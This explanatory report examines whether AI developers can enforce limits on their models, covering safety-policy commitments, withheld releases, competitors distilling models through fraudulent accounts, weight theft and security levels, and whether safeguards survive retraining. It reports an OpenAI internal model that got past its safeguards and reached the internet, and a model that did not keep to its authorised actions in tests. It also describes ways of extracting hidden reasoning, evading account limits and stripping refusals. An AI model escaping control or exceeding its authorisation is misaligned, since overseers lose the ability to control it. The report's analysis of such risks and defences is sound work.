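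Whether Anthropic broke a promise is disputed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the policy had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the employee accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The old policy did make Anthropic build better classifiers, so it goes too far to call such commitments from AI companies worthless, as some outsiders now do according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to become very hard, so the pledge was never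 tested in the conditions for which people had valued it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, explicitly lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

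This clause makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who already has one capable hacking tool gains little from a second. It makes less sense for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because each badly protected model is a separate source of risk, even if rivals are careless too.

Customers can force a change much faster than rivals. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The removal was mostly a product decision, so it is weak evidence about safety limits. But critics had accused GPT-4o of flattering users and encouraging emotional dependence, and a company that withdrew a popular model for those reasons would face the same protests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six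 months after restoring it, when by its own count only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

### Limits that companies kept

Developers have also held back some of their most valuable products. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5.

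OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

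The companies have slowed development as well as releases. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, even if it meant less growth. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after an internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

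On 30 November, eleven days after its shares went on sale, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. For a trial period, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. Anthropic had slowed down voluntarily, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. But the sacrifice was modest, since UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

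These cases are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which a company would sell any finished model because it is worth a great deal. But both companies had other leading models on the market, so withholding a risky one didn't leave them without sales. Some of their restraint may also have come from fear of the government, because by September every developer knew that the Commerce Department could switch off a model whose safeguards failed.

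### Anthropic's revenue after its exclusion

Anthropic kept growing after it refused the Pentagon's terms. In February 2026, shortly before its exclusion, the company put its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. By the end of July the figure had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters.

Anthropic's revenue more than quadrupled, but it might have grown even faster without the refusal. Besides the partner that switched to a competing model, other customers may have left quietly. A California court had also temporarily blocked the widest of the government's measures, so the revenue figure is weak evidence of what the full set would have done.

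Anthropic was also lucky in its timing. Amodei said in May that demand had grown far faster than the company had planned. A developer with more demand than computing power loses little revenue when one customer leaves, because another is waiting for the capacity. The same refusal would have cost Anthropic much more if demand had been weak. The publicity may also have brought in customers, in which case the same refusal would cost a little-known company more.

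The growth does show that a developer can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. Anthropic was large enough that it could have withstood even the loss of billions of dollars it had feared.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer can also put pressure on its customers. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, offers models from several companies. In August 2026 it was bought for $60 billion by SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's rival xAI. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

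OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company because the contract allowed cancellation for a limited time after a change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would obey OpenAI's terms. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, but said it would supply no new models in the meantime.

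Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, complained that his company had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But he also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic. Users could have kept access by paying OpenAI directly or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Cursor had also built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. A start-up whose whole product relied on one developer's model would have been in far more trouble.

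OpenAI never cut off Cursor. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, when the cut-off was due, and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Its users keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra, which had especially worried OpenAI in August.

OpenAI says the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. If so, the threat may have won OpenAI better terms than it had before. But neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and OpenAI has given few details of the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays a guess by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public. These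 explanations could both be true. Either way, OpenAI decided within about three months that it could do business with a company it had publicly called untrustworthy, so its customers may take the next such threat less seriously.

### Which limits last

Competition seems to do little to weaken a limit that few paying customers notice. Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and reports that it could do this at reasonable cost even when acting alone. Some other companies then added similar classifiers. Hardly any legitimate business needs instructions for making a nerve agent, so a developer loses few sales by refusing to provide them, and it would face a major scandal if it gave them out.

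Hacking is a harder case because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Developers have mostly responded by selling the full abilities to customers they have vetted and a restricted version to everyone else. This can stay commercially viable because the customers with the best reason to want the dangerous abilities can still buy them. It becomes harder to maintain when a rival sells an equally capable model without vetting.

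The limit least likely to last is a developer's promise to stop alone, for as long as necessary, because of a danger nobody has yet demonstrated. The losses start immediately and have no upper limit, and rivals gain from every month of the pause. Anthropic gave up that kind of promise but later accepted a six-week delay that it could withstand and could end when it chose. That delay is weak evidence about whether it would accept a delay of a year while its competitors kept going.

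Whether a developer can hold a large customer to usage limits, like those Anthropic set for the Pentagon, depends heavily on its other business. A company with plenty of other buyers can afford to keep its limits even if a rival then takes the contract.

The companies themselves seem to doubt that voluntary restraint will last. In November OpenAI asked for common industry standards, so that developers who take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei went further and argued that only writing the rules into law would ensure widespread compliance.

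## Can competitors copy a model through its own interface?

Even if a developer protects its weights and enforces its terms on customers, a rival can still build a model that does much the same things. The rival needs only a large number of the original model's answers, which it uses to train its own model. This is called distillation. The new model comes without the original developer's usage policy, classifiers or monitoring, because none of those are in the answers.

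### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software bugs. It collects prompts, say 50,000 real bugs from public code, sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them. It then runs each proposed fix and discards those that fail, along with any refusals. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict what the teacher wrote, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

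The company can also have the teacher write exercises or grade the student's attempts. The student then learns by trial and error, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher.

Developers routinely distil their own models, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. For a bank that wants to sort a million customer emails, the small model may do the job nearly as well for much less money. Google Cloud sells tools for distillation, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). But Google's terms forbid people to distil Gemini, its own family of models, without permission.

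### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer distilling its own model can see all these probabilities and train the student to match them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) traces the general idea back to 2006. A common measure of the mismatch, or loss, at each position in the text is

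loss = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

An outside customer normally gets only the finished text. The student then has to learn from the token y that the teacher happened to write, and the loss is

loss = −log q(y)

For example, suppose the text so far is "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" a probability of 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. With the teacher's probabilities, the loss is about 0.20 (using natural logarithms), and training can correct the student's probabilities for all three words, including "water", which is somewhat too high, and "milk", which is four times the teacher's. With text alone, the student gets only one word, probably "food". If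 so, the loss is about 0.92, and training makes "food" more likely without teaching the student how likely "water" is compared with "milk".

A customer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can learn the same thing from its text, but more slowly, by collecting more answers. Over thousands of continuations of that sentence, the three words would appear in the teacher's proportions. The average text loss would then equal the first loss plus about 0.75, a constant that reflects the teacher's own uncertainty and that the student can't reduce.

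A student model also learns more from longer answers, because it learns a little from each token. The final answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the reasoning may run to hundreds of tokens. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites earlier work in which students trained on a teacher's reasoning did substantially better on reasoning tasks than students trained only on final answers.

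### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said the laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges. The shares below are of the three laboratories' combined total.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic gave |
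| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
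| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product roadmap |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

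The total averages about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could get through that many in a few weeks, so a limit low enough to stop the average account would also stop many honest customers. If Anthropic had capped every account at 300 exchanges, the laboratories would have needed about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000. They could probably have managed that with some inconvenience, since Anthropic had found a single network of resellers running more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some accounts were probably much busier than average, and a limit would catch those, but their operators could respond by spreading the work more evenly.

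OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints on 12 February. In a memorandum to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning to longer processes that also involve synthetic data, data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

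Google described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at making Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world, so the problem is not confined to China.

In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of collecting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and had accused seven Chinese laboratories since February, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

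Two of the seven, Moonshot and DeepSeek, allegedly took prompts from their own customers. They passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day for each account, which is too few for any practical per-account limit to catch. Alibaba was less careful, averaging roughly 850 exchanges per account on its busiest day.

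The US government took up the accusations the same month in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek had taken from other models.

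China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also said distillation is a common and neutral way for models to learn from one another, which defends the practice more than it denies it. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports the ministry's claim that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*.

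### How much does a student learn?

The numbers of exchanges and accounts show how much the laboratories took, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its published report gives no measurements. Independent researchers have mostly tested smaller student models on narrower tasks.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained student models to carry out tasks on websites, using records of a teacher model's work. A student that learned from the teacher's actions and full reasoning completed 41.5% of the test tasks, compared with 33.6% for one that learned from the actions alone. The records were clearly still of some use with the reasoning hidden, though some of the student's success may have come from abilities it already had.

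In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained student models on reasoning text from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The students improved a lot on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but only a little on MATH, which has harder, competition-style problems. Difficult skills seem to transfer less easily, at least to small students.

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. *Beyond Imitation* cites work in which small models struggled to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones. A strong model may skip a step that it doesn't need but the student does. The paper tests for this by giving a student part of a teacher's correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. This problem matters less to companies like Moonshot and Alibaba, whose own models are already close to the frontier.

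The amount of text also somewhat limits what a laboratory could have learned. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, while developers train frontier models on trillions. So little text could not have given a model most of its knowledge of the world, but it could have trained a model that already had extensive knowledge to lay out its reasoning or judge an answer. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have taught a model much more, but MiniMax still had to supply the underlying model, the chips and the engineers.

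This suggests that distillation lets a capable competitor shorten the later stages of development but doesn't give it an exact copy. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours a tough response, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much a competitor gained from any one campaign. Even the White House's claim was fairly narrow. In an April memorandum summarised by ASIS International, a body for security professionals, the science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of products that appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks" for a fraction of the cost.

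### Do the refusals carry over?

Anthropic says that its safeguards "do not transfer" when another laboratory distils Claude by training a model on its answers. That must be true of classifiers, monitoring and account controls, but trained refusals might transfer. The new model learns to imitate whatever is in its training text, so if the laboratory asked Claude how to make a nerve agent and kept the refusal, the new model would learn to refuse too. But a laboratory that wants to copy Claude's coding ability will mostly ask about code, and has good reason to delete any refusals it gets.

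A student may therefore end up with much of the teacher's ability and few of its refusals, unless its developer trains some in. Anthropic says that a distilled model can even help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either subject. This is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with almost everything, but Anthropic has a strong interest in the conclusion and its report gives no results that others could check. Just Security also says that research suggests distillation can weaken safety training, but it claims only that the original guardrails "do not necessarily transfer".

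Safeguards against misuse can limit what a competitor copies from a model, but the competitor may then turn to a less protected one. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards in that area, and gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

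### How strong is the sceptics' case?

The accusers are all interested parties. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would also hold back its competitors. Anthropic also holds the strongest evidence, such as metadata linking accounts to named employees, and outsiders can't examine it.

The agencies' advisory also gives dates that conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the discrepancy.

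The agencies' claim that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is also hard to assess. Because of the export order, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its most capable models, and Z.AI made the attempt on Fable 5 that it describes. Moonshot has denied the accusation about Kimi K3, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

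Still, it seems likely that large-scale distillation happened. Three competitors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reported similar activity on their own systems, and Anthropic made specific claims that an innocent company could have tried to rebut. It is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from distillation.

Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", though he has admitted that his company trained on OpenAI's outputs. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, according to a South China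 Morning Post report cited in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Just Security replies that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It adds that authors can sue American developers in American courts, whereas the Chinese military might end up using what the laboratories extracted. These differences are real, but the hypocrisy charge still weakens the developers' moral claim to own whatever others learn from their models' answers. It doesn't affect whether a developer loses control when someone distils its model.

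### Defences

Anthropic's classifiers also look for coordinated patterns across many accounts, because a single request for help with data analysis looks innocent. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the signs the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately. A legitimate start-up running a large job overnight might show both signs.

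Anthropic has not said how often its classifiers are wrong, but even a low error rate would affect many people. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. It would catch 950 distiller accounts and flag 9,990 honest ones. A developer could reduce the harm by investigating before it bans anyone, as Anthropic says it does when it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation.

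**Account verification.** Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity and ban those who fail. This makes each false account more expensive, but the company has published no measure of how much distillation verification prevents. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Verification also doesn't stop companies from buying conversations that resellers have recorded, as SenseTime allegedly did. Anthropic has tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers had often posed as them.

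**Hidden or summarised reasoning.** In the web experiment, removing the reasoning cut the student's success rate by about a fifth. Cutting each block of reasoning to 250 characters lowered it further, to 26.8%, but a distiller who noticed this could delete the fragments and get back to 33.6%. Allouah and colleagues found that students still learn from summaries, so summarising protects a model less than it seems to. Some laboratories also got Claude to reveal its full reasoning. One sent over 12,000 requests using different techniques. Most failed, but it used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

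This defence makes it harder for honest users to check the model's work. A programmer who gets a wrong answer could often find the mistake quickly from the full reasoning, but a summary may leave the mistake out.

A developer can also change its model's answers to make them less useful for training while keeping them useful to read. Allouah and colleagues analyse this as a game between the developer and a student, the model trained on those answers. Each answer y has a value v(y) to the student. If the developer's model would normally give y with probability p(y), the developer's best defence is to give it with probability proportional to p(y)e^(−λv(y)), which makes the most instructive answers rarer. The student's best reply is to train harder on the instructive answers that remain, weighting each in proportion to e^(ηv(y)). A larger λ means the developer suppresses instructive answers more,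 and a larger η means the student favours them more.

Multiplying the two gives p(y)e^((η−λ)v(y)). If η equals λ, the exponent is zero, and the student is effectively training on the undefended model. A real student does worse because it has to estimate the values and can't train on answers it never received. But in the experiments, students that reweighted the answers were roughly 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that treated them all equally. A defence that seemed to limit a student to 40% accuracy might therefore let one that reweights the answers reach 60%.

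The leading defence multiplied the computing power needed to generate answers by about 2.9 on GSM8K. Allouah and colleagues' method multiplied it by about 1.6 and performed nearly as well against student models that adapted to the defence. Even the smaller increase is large for a company short of computing power, so a developer would probably use such a defence only on users it suspects of copying its model.

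The US agencies suggest a similar approach, in which developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers or move them to weaker models without telling them. Google says it has real-time defences that can degrade a student model's performance, but gives no figures. Secret changes are riskier for honest customers than a ban, because a wrongly suspected hospital might keep relying on worse answers, whereas a banned customer would know to complain. The agencies' milder suggestion, to give correct information with a different line of reasoning, avoids most of this danger.

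Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities, and evidence from industry partners helped it identify some of the February campaigns. Sharing these indicators is probably the best response to a competitor like Z.AI that moves to whichever developer has the weakest defences, but no one has published figures on how much it helps. If one company wrongly flags an innocent customer, several others could also ban them.

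These defences did not stop distillation in the first half of 2026. Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July than it had reported for all three laboratories in February, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic has since added protections, and The Business Times cites unnamed sources who said in November that American developers' safeguards had delayed a new Z.AI model.

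### Legal remedies

Secretly distilling Claude breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but a contract claim is little use against a company in China that signed up under false names. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three laboratories when Lichtenberg wrote, the day after the February disclosure.

A developer could also try US trade secret law, but it would have to argue that its model's answers are secrets even though it sells them to millions of people. Just Security calls this a novel question and suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, may fit better because the laboratories used false credentials. Prosecutors could bring charges under either law but would have trouble enforcing them against people in China.

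Just Security therefore proposes that the US government act in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to sell them American technology. The president could then use emergency economic powers to block the companies' access to American cloud computing and punish individuals, and finally cut the companies off from the US financial system. Just Security admits that China might retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earth metals that American industry needs.

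The first stage has a poor precedent. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Seventeen months later, by Anthropic's account, Z.AI was distilling Claude through false accounts. The listing restricted what American companies could sell to Z.AI, but it didn't help Anthropic recognise Z.AI when the company signed up under another name.

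Restricting computing power may do more, because a distiller still needs chips to train the student. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a new rule on computing. It also blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which replied that the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing power would stretch the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more. The loss would slow its own research as much as its distillation, and Moonshot would still have any answers it had already collected when it found more chips.

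## Can a developer recall weights that have been stolen or published?

A developer can't recall weights that have been stolen or published. Whoever obtains them has the original model, not just one that resembles it, as a competitor would get through distillation. The new holder can run the model where nobody monitors it, retrain it to drop its refusals, ignore any later version that fixes a flaw, and pass copies to other people. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible".

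In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then anyone who wanted the model could find it.

### What the developer has left

The developer can still go to court. A thief has probably broken laws on trade secrets and computer access, and someone who downloads published weights usually has to accept a licence. These remedies work fairly well against a company with customers and assets, but a foreign intelligence service has much less to fear from a lawsuit. A bank, for example, would be foolish to build its customer service on stolen weights, since one disgruntled employee could expose it.

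The holder also needs computing power. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). At one byte each, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, so the holder would need 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. Serving millions of people would take far more chips.

The need for hardware is a weak barrier for someone who wants to use a published model occasionally, because hosting companies rent access to it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A host can apply its own rules, but a customer who dislikes them can choose another host. A thief has fewer options, since a commercial host might recognise a stolen model. But the hardware needed to run a model of a given ability shrinks over time. According to Epoch AI's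 *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier or less.

### Security against theft

Developers and their critics mostly describe weight security using a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* explains that the RAND report lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. (Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.) The RAND report then defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack it would probably stop.

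| Level | Attack it should probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur's attempt |
| 2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate, or an insider |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading cyber power |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable cyber powers |

Levels 4 and 5 involve similar attackers and differ mainly in how badly those attackers want the model. A developer can therefore become less secure even if its defenses stay the same, because a foreign government may give much higher priority to stealing next year's model than this year's.

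In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security with Claude Opus 4, including more than 100 controls. It said these measures should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It didn't claim protection against sophisticated insiders or against states that specifically targeted the company, so the claim falls short of level 4. Nobody seems close to level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements for that level, appeared only in 2026.

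Even perfect security for the weights would not protect a developer's research methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A competitor who learns a better training method still has to train a model, but may need less time and money.

As far as the public knows, nobody has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. That is only weak evidence that the security works, since a skilled thief leaves few traces and a developer might not announce the loss. In January 2024, however, a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of its older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer. A developer that delivers its weights to customers therefore depends on those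 customers' security as well as its own.

The best-known breach of 2026 involved access to a running model. In April, a few members of a private online forum reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They used it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, and Fortune (2026) reported that they still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and, according to The Next Web, said it had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems. The breach was embarrassing because Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to sell openly. Since the users had no copy of the weights, Anthropic could end their access once it found them.

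### Can safeguards survive retraining?

A developer that publishes its weights might try to build in safeguards that are hard to remove, but most attempts have failed. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at a 2025 conference, Qi and colleagues retested published defences that were supposed to survive retraining. Small changes to the test, such as a different random starting point, sometimes defeated them. A defence can therefore look durable because its inventors tried too few attacks.

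Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which text about biological threats had been removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models this material through further training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few dozen steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

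However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The models were also small (Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters), and a larger model might work out more of the missing material. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because a model doesn't need to know about dangerous pathogens to write good emails, but it would be a poor programmer if it knew nothing about software flaws.

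Filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before training starts, which is a problem if it discovers a danger afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy that can be applied after training. They trained a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, then used its answers to train a copy whose weights had been partly scrambled. The copy learns to behave like the first model but picks up little of the suppressed ability. In small-scale tests on language and arithmetic, the removal was about as durable as with perfect filtering, and the method took 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power as training from scratch.

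These methods increase the amount of data and computing that an attacker needs. That may be enough to stop a lone extremist with a rented chip, but a state or a rival laboratory has the resources for the extra training. A developer can also test whether its model would be dangerous without safeguards. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It published the models because even this version stayed below the "High" level in its safety framework. The test doesn't rule out that better methods could later make the model dangerous, and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights if they do.

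None of this research helps if a developer publishes a model with few safeguards. Z.AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that it would help to develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. In a joint British and American test the following month, Kimi K3 assisted with offensive hacking "without pushback", in the words of The Decoder.

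### Military use against a developer's wishes

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT by further training one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had no way to stop that use. The tool may have had little practical value, since the model was small and already outdated, and the performance claims came from the researchers themselves.

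A few days later Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. They had needed Meta's permission because they intended to follow the licence, so until then Meta's ban had restricted the US military more than China's.

Some developers don't try to restrict how their models are used. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows almost any use. An army can run GLM-5.2 without negotiating a usage policy or depending on a supplier that could object.

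### How far behind are open models?

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure and its model closed, its limits on the model matter only until people can get the same capability from an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the best models by four months on average between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it took the best open model available on each day and measured the time back to the most recent date when no model was significantly better.

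The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the simulations used to test the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

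The true gap may be even wider. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

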